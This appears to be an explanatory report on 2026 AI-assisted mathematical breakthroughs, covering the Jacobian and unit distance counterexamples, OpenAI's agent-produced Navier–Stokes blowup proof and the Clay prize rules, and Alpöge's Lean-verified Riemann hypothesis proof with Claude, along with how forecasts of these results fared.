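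A counterexample in three dimensions also gives one in every higher dimension, because the map can leave the extra coordinates unchanged. The conjecture is true in one dimension, since a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. The two-dimensional case was still open in November, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

Nobody disputes that the conjecture is false, but Claude's share of the credit is harder to settle. The Next Web credited an AI in its headline, while the papers that followed cite Alpöge. Naskręcki's comment on the search suggests a good deal of human direction. People could therefore disagree about whether this result would count in a bet that required autonomous work.

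People quickly worked out why the counterexample exists. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) records an infinite family of counterexamples from Gallagher on 20 July and a geometric explanation from David Speyer on 23 July, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Tao published his own explanation between those dates. Arno van den Essen, who wrote a standard book on the conjecture, later found an elementary route to the example and set it out in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Gao also extended the construction, and discloses that the main idea was his and that Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing.

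### Is a counterexample easier?

Both conjectures turned out to be false, and many mathematicians find a refutation less impressive than a proof. Gowers at first mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and he spent an evening considering that it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. He expected a proof to take a major new idea, because it has to rule out every possible arrangement of points, but he could imagine a machine trying many things and getting lucky with a counterexample, since only one has to work. Bloom also said his surprise was "dampened slightly" when he heard that the result was a counterexample.

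Gowers has tried to make the difference measurable. He would rate a proof by the shortest set of hints that lets an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take up k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" is one bit of advice if the conjecture seems equally likely to be true or false, but log2(16) = 4 bits if experts see only one chance in sixteen that it is false. Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needs few hints in total. He thought the proof by which Guth and Nets Katz nearly settled a related problem about distances would need many more, though he admitted to "speculating wildly".

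The number theory in the unit distance proof is the main reason to doubt that the model just got lucky. Few people who study points in the plane know the work of Golod and Shafarevich, and those who did had reason to abandon the approach. Sawin explained that in any one number system the obvious generalisation gives roughly the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that larger systems will help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. He cautioned that it is tempting to call any proof obvious once it is complete. Arul Shankar read the model's working and concluded that current AI can have "original ingenious ideas".

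Wood was less sure that the model had done anything people couldn't do. She believed the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and told them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to. If she is right, a system can solve a famous problem without being better than the specialists at any single step, as long as it knows several fields and keeps trying when success looks unlikely. AI would then solve famous open problems sooner than forecasters expected, but each solution would be weaker evidence of general research ability than they had assumed.

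Refuting a conjecture can also require a substantial proof, so the contrast between proof and counterexample is not sharp. The Jacobian counterexample is a single object that a school pupil could partly check, but the unit distance counterexample is an infinite family of point sets, and showing that they have the required property takes several pages of number theory. Most of First Proof's problems required ordinary proofs, and AI systems supplied many of those too, although for much smaller statements.

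Gowers didn't expect his relief to last. In May he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked. OpenAI's ten results followed in August, on problems that had, in a description quoted by Willison, "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The results fit his prediction well, although at least one of them, the existence of non-sofic groups, again required finding an example.

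None of these tests measures the separate ability to build theories. First Proof's organisers cite the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman could prove only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics. In June the organisers said they had no concrete proposals for testing whether AI can produce useful definitions or interesting conjectures. Bloom noted that the unit distance result introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Litt said that many people in his field work on "*programs*, rather than *problems*", and that AI's effect there had so far been minimal. Gowers guessed that AI would soon be good at theory as well, but gave no date.

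### From "mildly interesting" to the Annals

Litt's forecast about "mildly interesting" conjectures had no date or list of problems, so the only fair way to judge it is by his own later comments. He called the April solution of Erdős problem 1196 "reasonably interesting", unlike earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. In May he found the unit distance result exciting in itself. The forecast had come true within about four months and was too modest by the fifth. A more specific forecast, that nothing better than "mildly interesting" would be resolved by the summer, would have been wrong.

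Mathematicians were also clearest in calling the unit distance result worthy of a leading journal. Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted it to the *Annals* and the editors had asked him for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close. Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal two months later, would have accepted it "for any journal". First Proof's referees described some of the June solutions as essentially publishable, a much lower bar. The Jacobian counterexample can be stated in three lines, but a leading journal would probably publish it because the problem is so famous. Gowers and Tsimerman, by contrast, were judging the quality of an argument, which is what Litt and Besiroglu had bet on, and they did so more than two months before Litt conceded.

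## Navier–Stokes and the rules of the Millennium Prize

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Gowers and Tsimerman could judge the unit distance proof by reading it, but the Clay Mathematics Institute judges solutions to its prize problems under a long set of written rules. The only earlier solution was Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, so the institute had never applied those rules to a solution by an AI.

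### Four statements, any one of which wins

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to every small piece of a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

The left side is the acceleration of the fluid, whose velocity is u. The terms on the right stand for friction (ν is the viscosity), differences in the pressure p, and any outside force f, such as gravity. A second equation, div u = 0, means that the fluid can't be compressed.

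The problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly stays smooth forever. If it doesn't, its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. A real fluid is made of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing it. Mathematicians have long known that two-dimensional flows stay smooth, and that three-dimensional ones do if they start slowly enough.

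A fluid's speed can grow without limit while its energy stays finite. Suppose a whirl of width L moves at speed 1/L. Its energy is roughly its speed squared times its volume, or (1/L)² × L³ = L. As the whirl shrinks toward zero width, its speed goes to infinity and its energy goes to zero.

Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, gives the institute's official version, which asks for a proof of any one of these statements:

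- A: In infinite space with no outside force, every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth for ever.
- B: The same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- C: In infinite space, some smooth start and some smooth force lead to a breakdown.
- D: The same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.

Fefferman says he wanted to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". Solvers can prove either that flows stay smooth with no outside force or that a flow breaks down under a force they choose. Scientific American reports that most experts leave the force out when they write down the problem because they have assumed it doesn't affect whether a flow breaks down.

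Smithsonian Magazine describes the problem as a yes-or-no question, which is right if there is no force. Under the institute's wording, A and C can both be true, because a fluid might always stay smooth without a force but break down under a particular one. At least one must be true, because if A is false, a fluid can break down without a force, which also proves C (a force of zero is smooth). A proof of C that relies on a nonzero force therefore meets the prize's terms but leaves A open.

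Being free to choose the force does not make C trivial to prove. Anyone can write down a motion that becomes infinitely fast and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force would normally become infinite too, and C requires it to stay smooth. The other terms in the equation therefore have to grow without limit and still cancel almost exactly, so that the remainder, which the force must supply, is smooth.

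### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D. In its proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and a vortex spirals inward while stretching. The vortex spins ever faster as it shrinks, but its energy stays finite.

OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and describes it as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". On 1 September the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and decided to try the model on all six that were still open. It ran many copies of the model at once as agents, organised into groups. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received versions A and B and others received C and D.

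The company also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a blowup that needed no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on, and switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. The written version is 166 pages long, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026).

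The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the computing cost several million dollars. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), which summarises an Estonian radio commentary, estimates at least $10 million for computing and electricity but doesn't explain the figure. Spread over all 300 billion tokens, $10 million would be about $33 per million tokens. By either estimate, OpenAI spent more than the $1 million prize.

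OpenAI's system solved one of the six problems it tried, but the company took agents off the other five as soon as Navier–Stokes looked promising, so this result is a poor guide to how often the system would succeed with the full effort. Ten weeks later Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with a competitor's model.

### A rumour and a dispute over credit

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had pioneered the use of the force to produce blowup. While most researchers in the area relied on computer simulations, Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation introduced a method that needs no computer. By 2023 he and Córdoba had used it to prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force.

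Their method builds a flow from infinitely many smooth layers. Tao (2026) explains that the broad, slow parts of the flow amplify fine ripples exponentially, until the ripples dominate and the next round begins. If each round lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time. But infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. For example, if the layers of the force have ripples of height 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with widths of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, the heights add up to 1, but the slopes are about 2, 4, 8 and rising, so the total isn't smooth. To keep it smooth, the heights must shrink much faster than the widths.

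Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up this method about a year before OpenAI's announcement, using models from several companies. On 15 August they obtained a proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and by 22 August they had checked it in Lean. They wanted to make the AI's proof readable, but published early, just before midnight on 7 September, after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers was "AI slop".

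Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to extending their methods to Navier–Stokes and said it wouldn't surprise him if somebody managed it with enough computing power and help from AI, according to RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego*. OpenAI had finished its Lean check on 6 September but had not yet told the public. Forecasters outside the companies often don't know whether a laboratory already has the result whose date they are trying to guess.

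OpenAI made its announcement about twelve hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge published. According to El Colombiano's *ChatGPT resolvió uno de los problemas más difíciles de las matemáticas*, which draws on an AFP report, Buckmaster complained that the company had become interested in the problem only after hearing of their work, and had taken a similar approach. He also complained of pressure and a lack of transparency, Infobae reports, but OpenAI disputes his account of the pressure. His drafts had passed through OpenAI's Codex, but he said he didn't know whether the company had used them and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

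OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted its effort, and says it later realised the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before publication, or that anyone looked up specific user data. It says that, "while unlikely", it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The company says it offered a joint announcement. It recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force, but claims Navier–Stokes for itself.

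The public evidence fits OpenAI's denial. Statements C and D are in the official description, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The agents also proved blowup for the Euler equations with no force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done, so they can't simply have copied the pair's proof. But hardly anyone else was pursuing a smooth force, and OpenAI itself leaves open a small chance that the pair's data was used in training. Outsiders can't check this without the company's records. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use an AI laboratory's tools on unpublished discoveries.

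Even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate, the rumour makes the result weaker evidence of what AI does unprompted. A mathematician who hears that somebody has solved a famous problem knows that it is worth a serious attempt, and OpenAI committed millions of dollars after hearing the rumour.

Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled by the solution and that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither of them. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for this body of work. The medal would then go to a person for ideas that AI systems completed.

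### Breakdown without a push

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a 79-page paper, which *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (2026) lists as *Finite-time blow-up for the Navier-Stokes equations*. In it they claim that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any external force. If that is right, statement A is false. Williams calls the result stronger than OpenAI's, and it would also answer the main complaint about the September proof, that a specially designed force caused the blow-up. According to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, Alpöge and Buckmaster hurried again, publishing before the final edit because they feared others would overtake them.

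Outsiders can check less of the November proof than of the September one. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported in late November that the proof depends on a numerical certificate, which the team had yet to release. Such a certificate is usually a computer calculation with guaranteed limits on its errors. Nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement matched the actual problem.

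OpenAI released its Lean code along with its manuscript. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) argues that the two don't match. An AI system that translates a proof from English into Lean has to resolve every ambiguity in the text, and may prove the theorem by a different argument. Hansen also presents a theorem that resolving such ambiguities in general is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop). That theorem is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent specialists from checking a particular 166-page text.

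His specific complaint about OpenAI's proof matters more for the prize than for the mathematics. If the formal statement is equivalent to C and Lean accepts the proof, then C is true even if the manuscript has gaps. But a journal would have to referee the manuscript, and a mismatch could delay publication or require a rewrite.

Other researchers have started to use the manuscript. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) constructs solutions that keep their shape as they shrink, and cites sections and appendices of OpenAI's text. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) followed in November. Papers like these may expose errors that a company's own check would miss, and they count as evidence under the prize rules.

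### From a journal to the prize money

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) reproduces the rules that the institute's board approved on 26 September 2018. For Navier–Stokes, the institute considers either a proof or a disproof. Each prize requires a complete solution to the problem as officially described, so a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, for example, couldn't win the Riemann prize.

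The solution must first appear in a mathematics publication of worldwide repute that has named editors, expert referees and a listing in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical literature. A manuscript on a company's website doesn't qualify, even with Lean code. The institute may relax these conditions if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, and a successful Lean check would give them a good reason to say so. The institute takes no direct submissions and ignores supplementary material from authors.

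Two years must then pass from publication, not from the announcement. If a journal published OpenAI's proof in December 2027, the institute couldn't consider it until December 2029. For the LEAP panel's question about 2030 to resolve yes on this result, the remaining steps would have to be finished in about a year.

During that time the solution has to win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute may look at papers and books by independent researchers, discussion at conferences, and other awards for the work. A proof checked in Lean would still need this acceptance, although the check should speed it up.

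If the institute thinks a widely accepted solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field. The institute decides after the committee reports. The deliberations stay secret for fifty years unless the institute's board and scientific advisers agree otherwise, and the institute does not explain its decision to the people whose work it examined. People who bet on the prize may therefore never learn whether the mathematics or the question of credit decided the outcome.

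The institute can award the money to one person or divide it among several. It gives special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior", and it may name the earlier authors in the citation or include them in the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a strong claim under this rule. Perelman declined the Poincaré prize because the institute had not included Hamilton. If the institute can't decide who deserves the credit, it may give no prize, and it will reconsider only if new information appears and another two years pass.

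None of these rules mentions AI. "Any person" may be eligible unless connected with the institute in certain ways, and an AI system is not a person in any ordinary legal sense. A company might count as one, because the rules define those connections by reference to a section of American tax law that covers some corporations as well as individuals. But the rules also provide for payment to a solver's "heirs", which suggests that the institute was thinking of human beings.

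OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize, but the rules have no procedure for claiming one. The institute watches the field and decides for itself whether to make an award, and a winner can refuse the money, as Perelman did. Whether OpenAI submits the proof to a journal matters more, because otherwise the proof may never satisfy the first condition. Another mathematician could publish a readable version, but the institute would then have to decide whether to credit that author, OpenAI's staff, the two Spanish mathematicians, or nobody.

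Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, had been sceptical about AI's prospects in 2025. After OpenAI's announcement, he told the news agency Europa Press that these were exciting times for mathematics, with much to consider, Infobae reports. The institute said that somebody had apparently solved the problem and that its own process would unfold calmly. In late November, its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* still directed readers to the 2018 rules. As of 3 December, the institute had offered no prize for Navier–Stokes.

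### An AI "operating independently"

In October 2024, Metaculus opened *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which asks when an AI will solve a Millennium problem or determine that it is undecidable, and have its proof or disproof published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Unlike LEAP's question, it requires the AI to work independently, but it does not mention the two-year wait or the institute's approval.

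In February 2025, the question had 14 forecasters on Metaculus, with a median date of December 2033 and a 39.3% chance of a date before 2030. By 19 June 2026, it had 17 forecasters, the median had moved to December 2035, and the chance of a date before 2030 had fallen to 26.5%. Between those dates, AI had won gold at the Olympiad and disproved the unit distance conjecture.

Most of the fall could reflect the passage of time. About 58 months remained before 2030 in February 2025, and about 42 in June 2026. If the event was equally likely in each month, given that it had not happened yet, a 39.3% chance over 58 months becomes 1 − 0.607^(42/58), or about 30%, over 42 months. The group is so small that three new forecasters could easily account for the remaining few points. Still, it is surprising that sixteen months of rapid progress in AI mathematics did not raise the figure.

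OpenAI's September result passes some of the question's conditions more easily than others:

- **A Millennium problem:** The result qualifies if the proof of C holds. The question accepts a disproof, and C is one of the official alternatives.
- **An AI system:** The 10,000 agents ran on one company's internal model, and other OpenAI systems did the Lean work and passed ideas between groups. Few people would object to calling this a system.
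- **Operating independently:** On OpenAI's account, people supplied no mathematical ideas, and the later prompts drew on the agents' own results. But its staff chose the versions of the problem, saw that the Euler solution was promising, moved the agents and had ideas passed between groups. A strict judge could call that research supervision.
- **A peer-reviewed journal:** No journal had published the proof by early December 2026.

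Independence would be harder to establish for the November paper, because Buckmaster and Alpöge wrote it and had spent a year on the approach. If both proofs are correct, the proof of the weaker theorem is the better candidate for this question.

Publication may take the longest. The human referees for a 166-page proof also have many other papers to review, including the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI put the number at 722, Mehta counts 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, and Williams counts 706 results. The *Annals of Mathematics* publishes around 40 papers a year, so 722 would fill it for eighteen years. Many of the manuscripts are presumably far below its standard, but referees have to read them to find out which.

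Software can take over part of this work. Axiom Math, a start-up, recently translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into computer-checked code. Its 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of code, which mathematicians can now build on when they check new results. Mehta warns that even computer checks "can slip".

If a journal accepts OpenAI's proof before 2030 and the question's judge considers the agents independent, the February 2025 forecast will score better than the June 2026 forecast by log2(0.393/0.265), or about 0.57 bits. If a journal accepts the proof later, or the judge rules that the agents had too much help, and no other result qualifies in time, the June forecast will score better by log2(0.735/0.607), or about 0.28 bits. The outcome may therefore depend on when a journal accepts the proof and how the judge interprets "independently", although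 forecasters probably thought the question was about the progress of AI.

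## The Riemann hypothesis and the forecasts it overtook

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the same day he and Buckmaster released their Navier–Stokes paper. Outsiders could check this proof immediately, and Lean's maintainers declared it correct within a day. Days earlier, the median Metaculus forecast was that the hypothesis would be resolved in 2035.

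### What the hypothesis claims

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get bigger. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, estimates how many lie below any number x. For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, an error of about 130. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can get.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann tied the error to the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

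Here s is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part and can be pictured as a point on a plane. The sum has a finite value only if the real part of s is above 1, but Riemann extended the function to the rest of the plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. He hypothesized that all of those other points have a real part of 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line.

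Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes, and the ripple from a zero with real part a grows roughly like x^a. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so a zero with real part 0.1 would have a partner with real part 0.9. At x = 10^20, the ripple from a zero on the line is about 10^10, while the ripple from a zero with real part 0.9 is about 10^18. If the hypothesis is true, the count of primes therefore stays as close to the estimate as it can.

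Computers can't prove the Riemann hypothesis by checking zeros. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed in 2021 that trillions of them lie on the critical line, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but a single exception further up would make the hypothesis false. David Hilbert put the problem on his list of major open questions in 1900, and many published theorems assume the hypothesis is true. Even so, Howlett reported in May 2026 in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* that hardly anyone was working on it.

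People who worry about AI had also treated the problem as a warning sign. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. In 2024, Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet" (Häggström, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, 2026). Sutherland helped check the proof two years later.

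### Six weeks with Claude

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt by Claude, in which a staff member asked an unreleased research version to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It did not find a proof, but Anthropic reported in August that it had raised the lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line to 67.2%. Mathematicians had raised this bound from a third in 1974 to 41.6% in 2020. Even a bound of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because infinitely many zeros could lie off the line and still make up a vanishing share of the total.

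Alpöge says the successful attempt began on 6 October, when OpenAI released its hundreds of manuscripts. They included the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that every zero has a real part below some fixed number smaller than 1. By 20 October he was exploring several approaches, including the distribution of primes. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several methods, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. The next day they also had a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so Alpöge then asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce the result. Alpöge published the day after the flotation.

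His four-page note only outlines the argument. It derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a version of the hypothesis, proved long ago, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To limit the number N of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial of degree d that has a zero repeated m times at every solution, just as (x − 3)² has a zero repeated twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so mN ≤ d, and N can be at most d/m. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, because mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody knows what it would mean to differentiate a whole number.

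In the extracts that Zvi reproduces, Alpöge says he was trying to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real one. Claude then suggested a long chain of theta lifts, which convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each link would imitate one repetition of a zero, and for a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain would have √X links. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says there were tens of such moments.

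Alpöge admits that he published before mastering much of the mathematics, but he expects the argument to become far simpler. He released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files instead of a readable paper.

### What was checked, and by whom

Outsiders had confirmed that the formal statement in Alpöge's code is the real hypothesis, although press accounts conflicted on whether they had. The Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics) certified that both the formal statement and the proof are correct in a joint statement on 21 November, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the joint statement.

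Mathlib contained the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed, so Alpöge and Claude could not choose an easier version. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that includes the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory have since vetted it. To check that Alpöge and Claude had proved this version, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found an exact match.

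The communities also checked the steps. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof file. Several programs then checked that file, including Lean's own kernel, the small part of the software that applies the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that it helps to have kernels written in different programming languages because they are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound. Any malicious code hidden in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with the checkers, because the raw proof file they read cannot run code.

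Sutherland published a detailed log of his own checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so neither the hypothesis nor any other unproved claim had been added as an assumption. A checker called nanoda accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. A third, lean4lean, initially did not finish checking five of the 175,187 files because they exceeded a computation limit, but accepted them when Sutherland raised it. HeadTopics reports that he also tested whether the proof yields statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, a good way to expose a faulty definition.

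*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that two of Sutherland's procedures were still running on 22 November: a repeat check of the full export with Lean's official kernel, and an end-to-end check. These were extra precautions, since the joint statement had already reported a successful check with that kernel. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, later repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. The proof could now be wrong only if all these programs share a flaw, or if number theorists have overlooked a mistake in a definition they know very well. That is less likely than an error in an ordinary long proof that a few referees have read.

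The checks also cover the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … They do not cover the wider classes of functions for which mathematicians expect the same to be true. Alpöge expects to extend the method to some of these.

### A proof that nobody has read

James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told the BBC that he was excited to have a solution and wanted to understand why the hypothesis is true. He was also somewhat disappointed that the proof came from AI and that, in his view, nobody yet fully understands it. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* relayed his remarks on 2 December, along with the BBC's report that researchers have more confidence in this proof than in OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes. A Lean check cannot provide the understanding Maynard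 wants, but Rubinstein has published a draft explanation of the methods, and other researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter arguments that specialists can follow.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University made public a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Masullo had shown his manuscript of more than 900 pages to other mathematicians months earlier but had not finished writing it, Williams reports. Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If the proof turns out to be correct, it will show that a person could prove the hypothesis without AI.

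The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, as its rules on publication and waiting periods require. Martin Bridson told the BBC in early December that the institute was still discussing whether Alpöge is eligible for the $1 million prize. He pointed out that the institute had written its rules before the age of AI.

### Did Claude do it autonomously?

Alpöge says he chose the problem, came up with the plan to combine two ideas and found the setting in which it worked, which contradicts headlines that credited an AI alone. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* also concludes that Claude "wasn't working autonomously". It is unclear exactly who did what, because Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or how much computing he used.

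A bet on autonomy is about whether the system needed mathematical guidance, and Claude received some at a decisive point, even though it may deserve credit for the proof. A doctoral student who finds a proof normally gets the credit for it, even if a supervisor suggested the problem and a promising setting. Claude seems to have contributed more than most such students, and Alpöge says it "far outpaced" him near the end.

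It is harder to say whether Claude could have managed without him. The failed attempt in the summer suggests it couldn't have then. But by October, OpenAI's new results were available, and Anthropic may have improved the model. A fair test would give the same version of Claude only what was public on 6 October and ask it for a proof with no further help.

Several forecasts depend on how much people contributed. Alpöge's proof doesn't meet the AI Impacts survey's condition of no further human input, or the Metaculus question's condition that the AI operate independently. If the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the proof, Claude's part would very probably count as substantial assistance under the LEAP panel's terms.

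### When people expected a proof

Most forecasts of the date were for a proof by anyone, human or AI. Häggström reports that the central Metaculus estimate was 2035 only days before the announcement, and Zvi notes that it had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so informed forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035. A second Metaculus question, listed beside isinlor's in November 2025, asked for a date for each of the six remaining Millennium problems. Its 21 forecasters put Riemann in December 2059, between Yang–Mills (May 2052) and P versus NP (September 2072).

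A median of 2035 still leaves some chance of a proof in 2026. Suppose the daily chance was constant and the cumulative chance reached 50% in mid-2035, about 3,140 days after the announcement. The chance of a proof in the last 41 days of 2026 was then 1 − 0.5^(41/3140), or about 0.9%. The real forecasts may have put more weight on the near future, but a proof in 2026 would still have been surprising.

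Claude was even more sceptical. The forecaster Peter Wildeford posted an exchange in which it put the probability of a proof within about 40 days at 0.05%, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". A forecaster who had said 0.5% would have beaten it by log2(0.5/0.05), or about 3.3 bits. When Claude reviewed its mistake, it recognised that being asked the question was a hint that somebody might already have a proof.

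Superforecasters did better. Williams reports that they gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. That figure covers every Millennium problem still open, so their probability for Riemann alone can't have been higher.

Tao's remark in October has been reported in several versions. Zvi quotes it, from a list of failed predictions, as "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050". Hindustan Times reports him theorising that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050, and Williams reports him saying that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A proof in 2026 would technically be consistent with "by 2050", but not with the claim that it needed something beyond current AI. All three accounts mention 2050 and a role for AI, but none includes a probability, so the remark is best read as a loose guess.

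The founders of Harmonic, whose system later solved five Olympiad problems in Lean, were much closer. *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028* records their 2024 forecast that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2029. They got both the date and the division of labour roughly right, though as founders of an AI company they had an obvious reason to be optimistic.

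Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* separated the possible outcomes most clearly. In readings from October 2025 and February 2026, traders gave people working with AI between 8% and 20%, AI alone 3%, people alone between 1.7% and 3%, and "no proof" between 75% and 86%. Only about twenty people had traded, so these prices are weak evidence of wider opinion. The terms also require publication in a prestigious journal, so if referees are slow, the market could still resolve to "no proof" two years after the Lean community certified one.

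Another market, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, stood at 5% in December 2025 and 3% the following April. Alpöge published first, so people who bet on NO should win even though the proof arrived before the deadline. Their bets are weak evidence of whether they expected a proof, because the market covered only OpenAI.

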